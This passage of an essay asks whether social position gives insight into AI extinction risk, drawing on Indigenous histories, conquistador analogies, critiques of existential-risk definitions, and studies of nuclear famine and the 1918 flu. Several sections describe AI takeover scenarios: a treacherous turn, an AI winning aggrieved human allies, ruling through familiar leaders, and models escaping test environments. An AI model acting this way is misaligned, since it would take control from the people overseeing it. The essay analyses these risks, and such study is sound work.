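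Some of Whyte's examples come from his own people, the Potawatomi. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some of them to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, a distance that Whyte (2019), in *climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe*, puts at about 1,000 miles. They had to adjust quickly to a different climate and ecosystem, and lost most of their direct relationships with the plants and animals they had lived among. Whyte and the policy analyst Preston Hardison compare such a loss to extinction, since a people that can no longer reach a species has lost it even if it survives elsewhere. The Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer calls today's climate crisis another case of "forced climate change adaptation".

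Whyte quotes other writers who go further. Larry Gross writes that Native Americans saw the end of their worlds and that "Indians survived the apocalypse". Lee Sprague says that Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have understood as a dystopian future. In January 2026, the host of a University of Oxford podcast on endings also said that for many colonised peoples the ending has already happened.

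Whyte's essay, which is about climate change, supports the claim that a people's world can end while many of them are still alive, that other people can bring this about, and that the survivors and their descendants then have to live with the result. He does not claim that Indigenous peoples can forecast human extinction. In AI terms, the outcome he describes is much closer to loss of control than to extinction. He describes his ancestors' nightmare as a society with "dramatically curtailed collective agency", which is almost a definition of disempowerment.

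Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods think that scholars of existential risk have trouble taking such histories seriously. Their book *Calamity Theory* (2021) is mainly a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, a genocide is a catastrophe but usually not an existential one, because humanity as a whole keeps its future. In a summary of the book, CAPAS's *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, Schuster calls this way of thinking "unnecessarily callous" to past mass violence. He adds that it shows too little concern for people whose lives and ways of life are under threat now, including from colonialist policies.

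A defender of Bostrom could fairly reply that the definition sorts events by their effect on humanity's whole future, and that putting genocide in another category doesn't make it less terrible. Schuster himself agrees that the risks on Bostrom's list need urgent study.

The charge is stronger as a complaint about evidence. If researchers classify conquest and genocide as smaller disasters, they may not think to study them to learn how a large group of people loses control of its future. Schuster's summary doesn't show that studying these cases would change anyone's estimate of the risk. It also omits that some people who worry about AI have studied them, though they have looked mostly at the winners.

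### What the conquered could teach about takeover

In 2020, four years before he signed the open letter on the right to warn, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a post for the research group AI Impacts about three conquests. He wanted to know whether a small force could take over a much larger society without being overwhelmingly superior, because people often assume that an AI system could not.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people, and two years later he ruled its capital. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and governed through him. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies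 had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before and the locals had not. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports around Africa. On this account, the conquerors had epistemic privilege about conquest, while the conquered learned about it by losing.

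Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the post "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive". Readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. He replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital, that it struck Cortés's allies too, and that Afonso had no help from disease. The objection is still serious for Pizarro, who arrived during a civil war and a devastating plague. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

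The question in the post is how so few people could win. Someone on the losing side would more likely ask how her people came to let the invaders in, and when they could still have stopped them. She would see even the events in Kokotajlo's summary differently. Some records could help answer her questions. Nahua writers, for example, described the fall of the Aztec capital in the Florentine Codex, and Titu Cusi Yupanqui, a son of the Inca ruler Manco Inca, dictated an account of the conquest of Peru in 1570.

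The Inca emperor let Pizarro approach because Pizarro promised to come in peace with gifts and useful information. After the ambush, the emperor's followers thought he would be safe if they cooperated, but Pizarro murdered him. Whyte infers that the Anishinaabe peoples of the Great Lakes, who include the Potawatomi, were probably surprised when American settlers assumed that they already had title to the land and had no need to form ties of kinship with the people living there. In both cases the mistake was less about the newcomers' strength than about what they wanted and which rules they thought applied to them.

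AI researchers worry that people could make a similar mistake with an AI system, which might behave well while it is weak and stop once it no longer has to. They call this change a treacherous turn. The history is a reason to examine how people convince themselves that a stranger shares their rules, as well as whether the stranger is lying.

By the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors, so at most about one attacker in eighty was Spanish. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and had good reasons to want it gone. They won the war, but the Spanish later broke the treaties and took power over them too.

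Kokotajlo draws the parallel himself. He suggests that a takeover could look like a fight between two human factions, one of which has AI advisers, rather than humans fighting robots. By the time the faction with the advisers wins, they may be the real rulers, though each step might have looked sensible to the people taking it.

The Tlaxcalans are an awkward case for the view that people already harmed see more. They sheltered Cortés after his flight from the capital and joined him against the Aztecs. They knew what the Aztecs were like, but they couldn't predict from that what the Spanish would be like, and their grievance gave them a reason to take a chance on the Spanish. They may have made the best choice available with what they knew in 1520. If an AI system ever needs human allies, people with a justified grievance against the current order would be obvious candidates.

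The third lesson is about dependence. Pizarro gave orders through the captive emperor, and the Spanish later ruled through Manco Inca, so people went on obeying a familiar ruler after someone else had taken control. Manco Inca seems to have learned a great deal from being a puppet, but too late to save the empire. He eventually escaped, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital.

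Colonists took much longer to gain control in the Great Lakes. Whyte notes that for centuries French, British and American colonists could not dominate the Anishinaabe and their allies, and would have thought it a fantasy that their descendants could. A people can deal with newcomers from a position of strength for generations and still lose control of its future. That makes the region a better comparison for gradual disempowerment than Mexico, where the conquest took two years.

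Whyte also describes how the Menominee bargained from weakness. They once lived across 10 million acres but ended up on a reservation about fifty times smaller. In the 1850s they built a timber business that cuts trees at a rate the forest can sustain. Whyte writes that people who negotiate with a much stronger party often settle for the economic benefits, but the Menominee also kept a forest that their descendants use for ceremonies, family life and teaching. For people who expect to depend on AI, the example suggests deciding early what they most want to keep, while they still have something to trade.

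### How much of this carries over to AI

One reply is that survivors of a catastrophe have not experienced extinction. *Colonial Ends/Ends of Life* (Woodard, 2025) treats genocide, apocalypse and extinction as different and incompatible categories of ending. Extinction, unlike the conquest of Mexico, would leave no witnesses, so the reply succeeds against the claim that survivors know better what extinction would be like or how likely it is.

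Survival might even mislead people about extinction. On the Oxford podcast, a Diné and Apache health researcher said that Indigenous peoples had survived every attempt to eradicate them, and that "we will always be here". This makes sense as a commitment to future generations, but it would be unsafe as a forecast, because colonisers destroyed some peoples completely, leaving no one to draw the opposite lesson.

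The reply is much weaker when the subject is loss of control, which several peoples have lived through. An AI system that killed everyone might also have to gain power first, perhaps by winning allies and hiding its aims. We can learn about those earlier stages, though not the last one, from survivors' records.

Another reply is that anyone can learn history. No one alive today saw the fall of the Aztec capital, so a Nahua teenager and a Norwegian one both have to read about it. Dror uses Jane, the expert on civil rights, as an example of how far such learning can go. Kokotajlo is a more modest example, since he had not heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing the post.

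This reply is right in principle, but to learn history, people need a reason to look for it and sources they can find. Whyte says that most Americans have never heard of the Anishinaabe and that state schools in the Great Lakes region teach their history unfairly or not at all. A Potawatomi child may hear at home what her classmates would have to look for in a university library. This is the kind of contingent advantage that Dror accepts, and better schools would reduce it.

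Vanello thinks survivors of a wrong understand something others can't fully learn, which is what it is to live as someone to whom it happened. He compares Holocaust survivors with historians, who may know far more about how the Holocaust came about but whose testimony could not simply replace a survivor's. In his view, the pain of fitting what happened into one's life is part of what made the act wrong. He doesn't conclude that survivors are better placed overall. If he is right, people who live with the results of conquest can tell us something about how bad a permanent loss of control would be, but this wouldn't make them better at estimating its probability.

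The most damaging reply to the analogy is that an AI need not behave like an empire. The conquistadors were humans who wanted wealth and subjects, which gave them some reason to keep the people they conquered alive. The AI in Yudkowsky's forecast has no use for people except for their atoms, so it would have no reason to leave survivors on a reservation. Conquest is therefore a poor guide to what a victorious AI would do. If this reply counts against Indigenous testimony, it counts equally against Kokotajlo, whose argument also depends on AI systems resembling conquistadors in some ways.

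But only the AI would be new in this comparison. The losing side in an AI takeover would still be human beings, who have rivalries that an outsider could exploit and tend to judge strangers by their own rules. They might also keep obeying familiar leaders who had lost power. The lessons from conquered peoples are mostly about the losing side, and they don't depend on the AI having an emperor's ambitions.

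How people ask for this knowledge matters. Whyte complains of would-be allies who treat Indigenous peoples as "resources that can be used for better or worse purposes" to advance humanity. He recalls the nineteenth-century "friends of the Indian", who believed they were helping when they supported breaking up Indigenous land into private property. AI researchers would be repeating the pattern if they collected stories of conquest to protect everyone else and gave the storytellers no say in what followed.

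## The case that a shared danger is still described from somewhere

People can doubt the universality argument without claiming that anyone sees extinction more clearly than anyone else. Even if extinction threatens everyone equally, somebody has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, which causes to study, and which scenarios are plausible enough to worry about. Like everyone else, the people who decide have a particular position in society, and it may affect their decisions.

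This view needs only the weakest of Wylie's three claims, that nobody has a view from nowhere. Even if the universality argument is right that no social position gives better insight into extinction, every position could still affect how people describe it, and then it would matter who does the describing. The archaeologists who kept asking what had happened to the big-game hunters may have dated every spear point correctly, but they still overlooked much of what the Paleoindians ate.

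Cremer and Kemp (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *Democratising Risk*. They think the academic study of human extinction is overdue, but they object to the assumptions its founders built it on.

### How a definition decides the verdict

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines it in terms of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include extinction, but anyone who applies them to other outcomes needs some idea of what that potential is.

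Bostrom lists four kinds of existential catastrophe, and in all of them humanity fails to reach "technological maturity" or to make good use of it. He uses that term to mean roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp trace this ideal to three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to become, or give rise to, beings with far greater capacities. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists think that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now.

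Suppose that humans live sustainably and equally for the next billion years but make no more major technological progress. This is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's typology, like a nuclear war that kills everyone next year, but not on a definition that covers only extinction. Ord would object that a society without new technology would eventually die of natural causes, such as an asteroid. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody has shown this, and that people could build defences against asteroids without building everything else. But we have already supposed that the society lasts, so the two definitions classify it differently even when everyone agrees on the facts.

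Cremer and Kemp say that Bostrom's definition treats the two outcomes as morally equivalent, which is a little unfair, because outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad. But the category has practical consequences. The rule of thumb Bostrom bases on it, quoted in Højme's *Whose Survival?* (2019), is to maximise the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. By that rule, a plan that prevented nuclear war by settling humanity into permanent equality and technological stagnation would achieve nothing.

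The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist and now one of the movement's harshest critics, distinguishes three meanings of "extinction" in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023). In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. In final extinction, it dies out and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it leaves successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres argues that transhumanists and their allies ultimately care only about the final and normative kinds, so they could welcome a future in which better beings replaced us.

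| Outcome | Does *Homo sapiens* die out? | Is it an existential catastrophe for Bostrom? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Humans live equally for a billion years without major technological progress | Not in that time | Yes |
| Flourishing posthuman successors take over, and the last humans die out | Yes | No, on Torres's reading |
| A misaligned AI kills everyone and turns the world into paperclips | Yes | Yes |

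The definitions coincide in the paperclip case, which matters most to the universality argument. Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would probably want to avoid extinction, and that universal extinction risks are easier to identify than universal existential risks. The argument's premise therefore holds for the AI that Yudkowsky fears, since nobody has to be a transhumanist to regard it as a catastrophe. This reasoning doesn't extend to other existential catastrophes, because people have to agree on what a good future is before they can agree that they have all lost it.

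People who agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about how bad it is. Bostrom has considered a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future, which comes to 10⁵² people in expectation. Suppose a project would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Its value depends on who counts:

Counting possible future people: 10⁵² × 10⁻¹² = 10⁴⁰ lives

Counting only the 8 billion people alive now: 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.008 lives

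These two people agree about the danger and about what the project would do, but one would spend almost anything on the project and the other would not make even a small effort for it.

But the gap matters much less when the risk is large. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people alive now, which is enough to alarm someone who gives future people no weight. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, Ozy Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect dangerous systems soon, and do not rely on tiny probabilities multiplied by vast numbers of digital minds. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

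Definitions can affect even the facts people report. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. Suppose two forecasters both see a 4% chance of extinction from AI and a 6% chance of a permanent AI dictatorship. If one reports the risk of existential catastrophe (10%) and the other reports the risk of extinction (4%), readers will think they disagree. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which would prevent this confusion.

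### Who chooses what to study

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's values reflect those of the few people who built and funded it. Its main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. Much of the money has come from technology fortunes. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna founded, had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI.

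They also offer some evidence that the values are unusual. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be rarer still. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, though that figure describes transhumanists rather than the people who study extinction.

None of this shows that wealth or an Oxford post gave anyone these values. Some researchers were surely utilitarians first and joined the field because of it. But donors can shape a field without changing anybody's mind, by hiring people who already share their vision of the future. The definitions would then reflect the donors' position even if every researcher was sincere.

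Position may also affect which causes researchers study. According to Cremer and Kemp, the field's key texts tend to assume that a powerful technology can't be stopped, and so focus on making it safe. In terms of the earlier formula, these researchers set P(built) close to 1 and study P(extinction, if built). Someone who earns a living from technology, or takes money from people who do, might find that assumption easier to accept than a trade unionist would. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon over Vietnam.

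This criticism was fairer in 2021, when they first published it, than it is now. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the technology, and more than 1,200 AI company employees have asked for tools to pace it. So people close to the founding group have come to question the assumption, which suggests that their position didn't determine what they could think.

To show that something could kill every human being, researchers have to imagine how. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp think this favours dangers about which little is known. Climate scientists have enough data to rule out many scenarios, but nobody can yet rule out the scenarios about AI. A ranking that depends so heavily on speculation, Cremer and Kemp write, will inevitably express "researchers' personal preferences, biases, and imagination" to some degree.

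Cremer and Kemp are probably right that imagination has played a large part, but ranking dangers by the amount of data is not neutral either, because it puts every new technology last, however dangerous it is. The evidence about AI has also grown since 2021. Researchers no longer have to imagine an AI system breaking out of a test environment, because two of OpenAI's models did it in 2026. They still have to imagine most of the steps between such an escape and everyone's death, so Cremer and Kemp's point applies to those steps.

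### Whose survival

Højme thinks the word "humanity" is the first problem. Bostrom wants to protect Earth-originating intelligent life and the values it might share, and Højme objects that this abstraction leaves out people's actual lives. He borrows the idea of grievability from the philosopher Judith Butler, for whom a life is grievable if its end would count as a loss. People who can't rely on food or shelter, and whom no institution would help in a crisis, are ungrievable, and a plan to save humanity could succeed completely without saving any of them.

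Højme gives the example of an asteroid that will hit the Earth in six months. Humanity can survive only by sending a few spacecraft to found a colony elsewhere. He doubts that anyone would choose the passengers to represent the diversity of the species. He expects most of the seats to go to people with money, power or connections, and notes that governments in the Cold War planned to save royalty, officials and senior officers first.

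In this story "humanity survives" is true even though almost everyone dies, which is a good reason to ask who is included whenever somebody proposes to save humanity. The claim that extinction would kill everyone still holds, because if some people escape on a spacecraft, humanity hasn't gone extinct. Hobson and Corry (2023) also point out in *Existential security* that people have often drawn the boundary of humanity to exclude others as "savages", and they fear that powerful states could pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

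Torres is one of the critics who say that elites worry about extinction because it would reach them too. On 30 May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among its many signatories. Torres responded on Twitter the same day. In the edited version of the response in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), Torres makes this charge and adds that lesser risks that harm marginalised people "don't get signatures like this".

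Torres accepts the premise of the universality argument, that if AI kills everyone, marginalised groups lose along with everyone else. But Torres says these groups also lose if the money goes into preventing hypothetical disasters, because they will still be ignored. So groups with an equal stake in extinction can have very unequal stakes in whether people spend their time talking about it.

The remark only partly explains why elites care. Brennan describes people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets, which will never protect the givers. The remark also fits awkwardly with the essay Torres published twelve days later, according to which many of the people most worried about extinction don't ultimately mind whether *Homo sapiens* survives. Both could be true of someone who hopes to upload his mind and live forever, and Torres mentions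 that Sam Altman signed up in 2018 to have his brain preserved. But it is hard to see how both could be true of most of the signatories.

### Dangers that get less attention

In February 2025 Chinasa Okolo made a similar complaint on behalf of whole regions. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) introduced commentaries at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and Oceania. Okolo argues that a Western framework dominates AI safety, and that discussions focus disproportionately on speculative existential risks while minimising present harms. African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences, and common tests of AI models rely on English and on knowledge of American law and history.

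These facts support the claim that the tests miss things, though they don't show that extinction is unlikely. A model that behaves well in English may behave badly in Quechua, and a laboratory that never tests in Quechua won't find out. If a model's safeguards failed in an untested language, that could matter for large dangers as well as small ones.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes what a model can do from what happens when an institution uses it. Government safety institutes test whether models can deceive people or help build biological weapons. They rarely test for failures such as machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an example that a UN scientific panel highlighted. Orembo calls the fears about the most advanced models legitimate, but asks who gets to define a safety problem. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026,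 Costa Rica's science minister observed that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. That is a better argument than Okolo's for bringing more countries in, because it identifies two things those countries lack, access to the systems and the means to test them.

Many critics go further and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if it does all this, it distracts people from the harms AI is causing now.

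Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of doom do. Executives dominated technology policy long before anyone asked them about extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that more attention to one danger always means less for another.

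Governments' later actions fit this view. Lawfare reported that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI mentioned neither deepfake fraud nor AI-powered biological threats. If concern about extinction had been drawing politicians' attention away from present harms, those harms should have received more attention once politicians lost interest in extinction. Instead, both seem to have received less.

Still, Swoboda and colleagues' evidence is mostly about American legislation, and they admit that some distraction is possible. The distraction argument is more convincing about small, fixed budgets than about public debate. For example, a safety institute with ten testers can't assign all ten to biological weapons and also check medical translations into Kikuyu.

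### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Suppose the owner of a boarding house installs a single smoke alarm, outside his own bedroom. If it goes off, there is probably a fire, and the tenants would be foolish to ignore it just because he bought it for himself. But if it stays silent, the tenants in the far wing have no reason to assume they are safe.

Many objections to the study of extinction are about who funds and conducts it. These objections are good reasons to look for dangers that affluent researchers would overlook, but they don't justify dismissing a danger those researchers have found. Cremer and Kemp partly accept this. They write that whether a view is representative "says nothing" about whether it is right, and that the problem is relying on one unrepresentative view when so much is uncertain.

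The origin of a belief matters more if the person would have held it whether or not it was true. Tenants learn nothing about whether there is a fire from an alarm that goes off every night. If a researcher's estimate of the risk from AI came entirely from his temperament and favourite novels, we should ignore it. But ignoring an estimate of 10% returns us to what we believed before we heard it, not to an estimate of zero, and we still have to look at how AI systems behave.

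The critics have positions too. A second Brookings commentary, *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), argued that existential risk was not an urgent priority, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. A year later, the signers of the July 2026 letter reported that leading companies believed they could be close to automating that research. The commentary discloses that Meta, which builds AI, donates to Brookings, and adds that donations did not influence its findings. Nick Clegg, whom Swoboda and colleagues list among the sceptics, was Meta's president of global affairs when he voiced his doubts in 2024. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Dismissing everyone with an interest in the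 answer would therefore exclude nearly everyone who writes about the question.

People in different circumstances would judge even the equal society without new technology differently. A healthy professor might find it attractive, while someone with a disease that only future medicine could cure might agree with Bostrom that it would be a catastrophe, even if they cared nothing about colonising space.

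Worry about extinction has also spread well beyond the people who first wrote about it. Organisers of the 2023 statement wrote in TIME that more than 100 AI professors had signed it and that most signatories were academics who didn't work for industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* lists philosophers, legal scholars, economists, and pandemic and nuclear scientists among the signatories. Some critics of the field's priorities also take the danger seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) rejects an exclusive focus on superhuman AI but does not dismiss the long-term risks, and Torres supports a moratorium on AI research.

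The signatures show that people don't need to be transhumanists, or rich, to fear extinction from AI. Their number is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because the signers may not have reached it independently. Torres notes that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the fear, and a hundred professors persuaded by the same book don't provide a hundred independent judgements. Surveys of risk estimates are a better test of how much position matters than lists of names.

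If researchers' positions affect what they notice, the obvious remedy is to include researchers from more positions. Cremer and Kemp cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with a mathematical model that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually stronger but similar people. Members of a diverse group get stuck in different places, so one can often carry on where another has stopped. This is a good reason to involve Orembo's testers and Okolo's contributors in finding out how AI systems fail. The result is less helpful for deciding what counts as a catastrophe, because everyone in the model agrees about which solutions are better.

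## Whether a catastrophe reaches everyone in the same way

People who reject the universality argument often say that catastrophes hit the poor first and hardest. If so, the poor might learn about a catastrophe while everyone else still feels safe. But the harm may be less unequal than these critics suppose, and people who suffer early don't necessarily learn what is coming. Scholars of climate change have argued about this inequality since 2009, mostly through a single image.

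### Lifeboats for the rich

After 25 years of reading Marxist and postcolonial theory, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty decided that it had not prepared him to make sense of climate change. In a 2009 essay, republished by Eurozine as *The climate of history*, he started the dispute by writing that, unlike in the crises of capitalism, "there are no lifeboats here for the rich ...". His evidence was a drought in Australia and fires in wealthy neighbourhoods of California.

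In the same passage, Chakrabarty says that climate change will worsen the inequalities of capitalism and that some people will gain for a time at the expense of others. He still denies that there are lifeboats, because every society, capitalist or socialist, depends on physical conditions that nobody chose, such as the range of temperatures in which wheat and barley grow. Savings can carry a rich family through a recession but would be little use if harvests stopped.

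Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind*, object to treating humanity as a single actor. They argue that humankind in general neither created the fossil-fuel economy nor keeps it going, and that nobody can understand the ecological crisis without looking at inequalities within the species. They also reject the claim that the rich will have no lifeboats, arguing that the rich will have them for as long as there are human societies on Earth. They point to the different fates of black and white neighbourhoods in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. McAfee, in *The politics of nature in the Anthropocene*, agrees that the rich "may face the same storms but they do have lifeboats". Jessica Barnes makes a similar point about the Californian fires, which probably do less damage to households that have insurance and a car to flee in.

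Chakrabarty (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene*, answered these critics together. He repeated that climate change hits poorer nations and poorer people harder, but added "for now and in the immediate future". He thinks that it will reach the rich too if nobody stops it: "They are not affected in the same way, but they are all affected." A collapse of the human population would hurt the poor much more than the rich, but it would also deprive the rich of the cheap labour they depend on, and their descendants would have to live on the same unfriendly planet. He found it ironic that scholars on the left share the belief of some rich people that the rich can always buy their way out.

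The two sides disagree less than the lifeboat image suggests. Both accept that the poor suffer first and most. Malm and Hornborg's denial applies only while human societies exist, so it doesn't conflict with the claim that extinction would spare nobody. The two sides still disagree about how well money protects people in catastrophes short of extinction. A lifeboat only delays people's deaths unless a ship picks them up or they reach land. Insurance is limited in a similar way, since it can pay to rebuild one burnt street but not a state in which every street has burnt.

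In his weakest argument, Chakrabarty asks why rich nations, which have never been known for altruism, would do anything about global warming if they could buy their way out. That is a good reason to hope that the rich can't escape, but it isn't evidence that they can't. What the rich believe also matters, because a billionaire who trusts his bunker has less reason to help prevent a catastrophe, even if the bunker would fail him. *A bunker of one's own* expects the super-rich to respond to ecological decline mainly by shutting themselves away from everyone else, as they already do.

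Chakrabarty has since kept to his middle position. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of a later book, he calls the history of empire, capitalism, slavery and racism "a necessary but insufficient framework" for understanding the human predicament. That seems right for exposure as well. Such a history can explain a lot about who will be living on the flood plain, but not the temperature at which wheat fails.

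### Famine after a nuclear war

Neither side quantified the inequality, but researchers have done so for nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, and most of the deaths might come from hunger in countries that no bomb had hit. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The article describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly, so these estimates are for a global catastrophe with survivors.

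Xia's team used a climate model to work out how six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They then put these changes into models of fisheries and of maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat crops. They calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten their stores, assuming that countries had stopped trading food. In the largest war, the bombs themselves would kill 360 million people. By the end of the second year, about another 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied would have no food, if each country fed as many people as it could at a basic level and gave the rest nothing.

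The figures below show how the change in available calories in the second year would vary between countries if farmers kept raising livestock as before. In the smaller war, India and Pakistan use 250 weapons.

| Country | India–Pakistan war, 27 million tonnes of soot | US–Russia war, 150 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | −83.1% | −99.0% |
| China | −64.0% | −99.5% |
| United States | −62.0% | −98.8% |
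| United Kingdom | −40.5% | −89.0% |
| India | −2.0% | −66.8% |
| Pakistan | +18.5% | −85.3% |
| World | −33.4% | −81.3% |

In the smaller war, Russia loses most of its food without fighting, while the cooling barely affects harvests in the two countries that fight. (The model leaves out fallout and wrecked infrastructure, which would be terrible in both.) This is because of latitude. Crops in Russia and China already grow near the lowest temperatures they can tolerate, while those in India do not. So the United States, one of the richest countries, loses a far larger share of its food than India does. Australia is an exception among rich countries, because it gets almost half its calories from wheat, and spring wheat does fairly well there in the model. New Zealand would also suffer less than most. Any refuge in this scenario would depend mainly on geography, though money would help people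 reach it.

Many African and Middle Eastern countries import much of their food, so an end to trade would hurt them severely even if their own harvests survived. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, reports research suggesting that poor countries may face malnutrition unless trade continues and they receive a great deal of aid. Jehn also describes a model in which countries prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths by continuing to trade and quickly switching to other foods, such as seaweed and relocated crops. If that model is right, much of the inequality would come from decisions people make after the war. The export bans during the rice crisis of 2007–08 are a small example of such decisions going badly.

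The numbers are uncertain. Estimates of how well modern cities would burn are so far apart that, by Jehn's account, some make nuclear winter impossible and others guarantee it. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere than Xia's team assumes, but other scientists can't easily check this because the laboratory's data and code are hard to obtain. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, found too many uncertainties to say what the effects would be. A later study of maize alone, which PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* describes, puts the loss of production at 7% after a regional war and 80% after a global one. These losses are close to those in the earlier work. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because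 many studies in this small field rely on the same climate simulations. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*|

 report, due to go to the UN General Assembly in 2027, may narrow the range.

The model is also of little use for studying class. It assumes each country distributes its food either evenly or in the way that keeps the most people alive, and no real government would manage that. We need evidence from a past catastrophe to see how the effects differ between rich and poor.

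### The influenza of 1918

In a 2006 study in *The Lancet*, Christopher Murray and colleagues roughly estimated how many people the 1918–20 influenza pandemic killed in countries with good death records by comparing deaths in those years with deaths in the years around them. The death rate varied more than thirtyfold across populations, and income per head explained a large part of the variation. They estimated that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries.

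The virus reached nearly every part of the world, so in one sense everybody faced the same danger. Doctors had no vaccine against it and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed, so the rich could not buy a cure. But they were probably better fed and less crowded, and had someone to nurse them. These advantages gave them some protection, though nobody had arranged them for that purpose.

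We can't extend the thirtyfold gap to extinction, because the death rates of rich and poor must converge as the overall rate rises to 100%. Imagine a world with a rich half and a poor half. If a disease kills 1% of everyone, the poor can die at thirty times the rate of the rich. If it kills 90%, the poor can die at no more than 1.25 times the rate of the rich, because even if every poor person dies, 80% of the rich must also die to bring the average up to 90%.

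Even if a catastrophe killed 90% of people, all the survivors might be rich. As a catastrophe gets closer to killing everyone, the gap in death rates between rich and poor has to shrink, but the survivors could still all be rich. Such a catastrophe could rightly be called universal because of who died, and the most unequal event in history because of who survived. Only the deaths of the last survivors would settle the question in favour of the universality argument.

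### Three ways AI could go wrong

Whether an AI catastrophe reaches everyone in the same way also depends on how quickly it happens and whether anyone survives. Three accounts in the literature lead to quite different answers about who suffers first.

| Path | Who suffers first | Who could notice early | Is the end the same for all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover that kills everyone | Nobody in particular | People who test or defend against AI systems | Yes |
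| Gradual disempowerment | People whose influence rests on their work | Workers, unions, local officials | Only if owners and rulers lose control too |
| Accumulating harms | People whom AI already harms | Victims, and anyone who compares their cases | Probably not, unless everyone dies |

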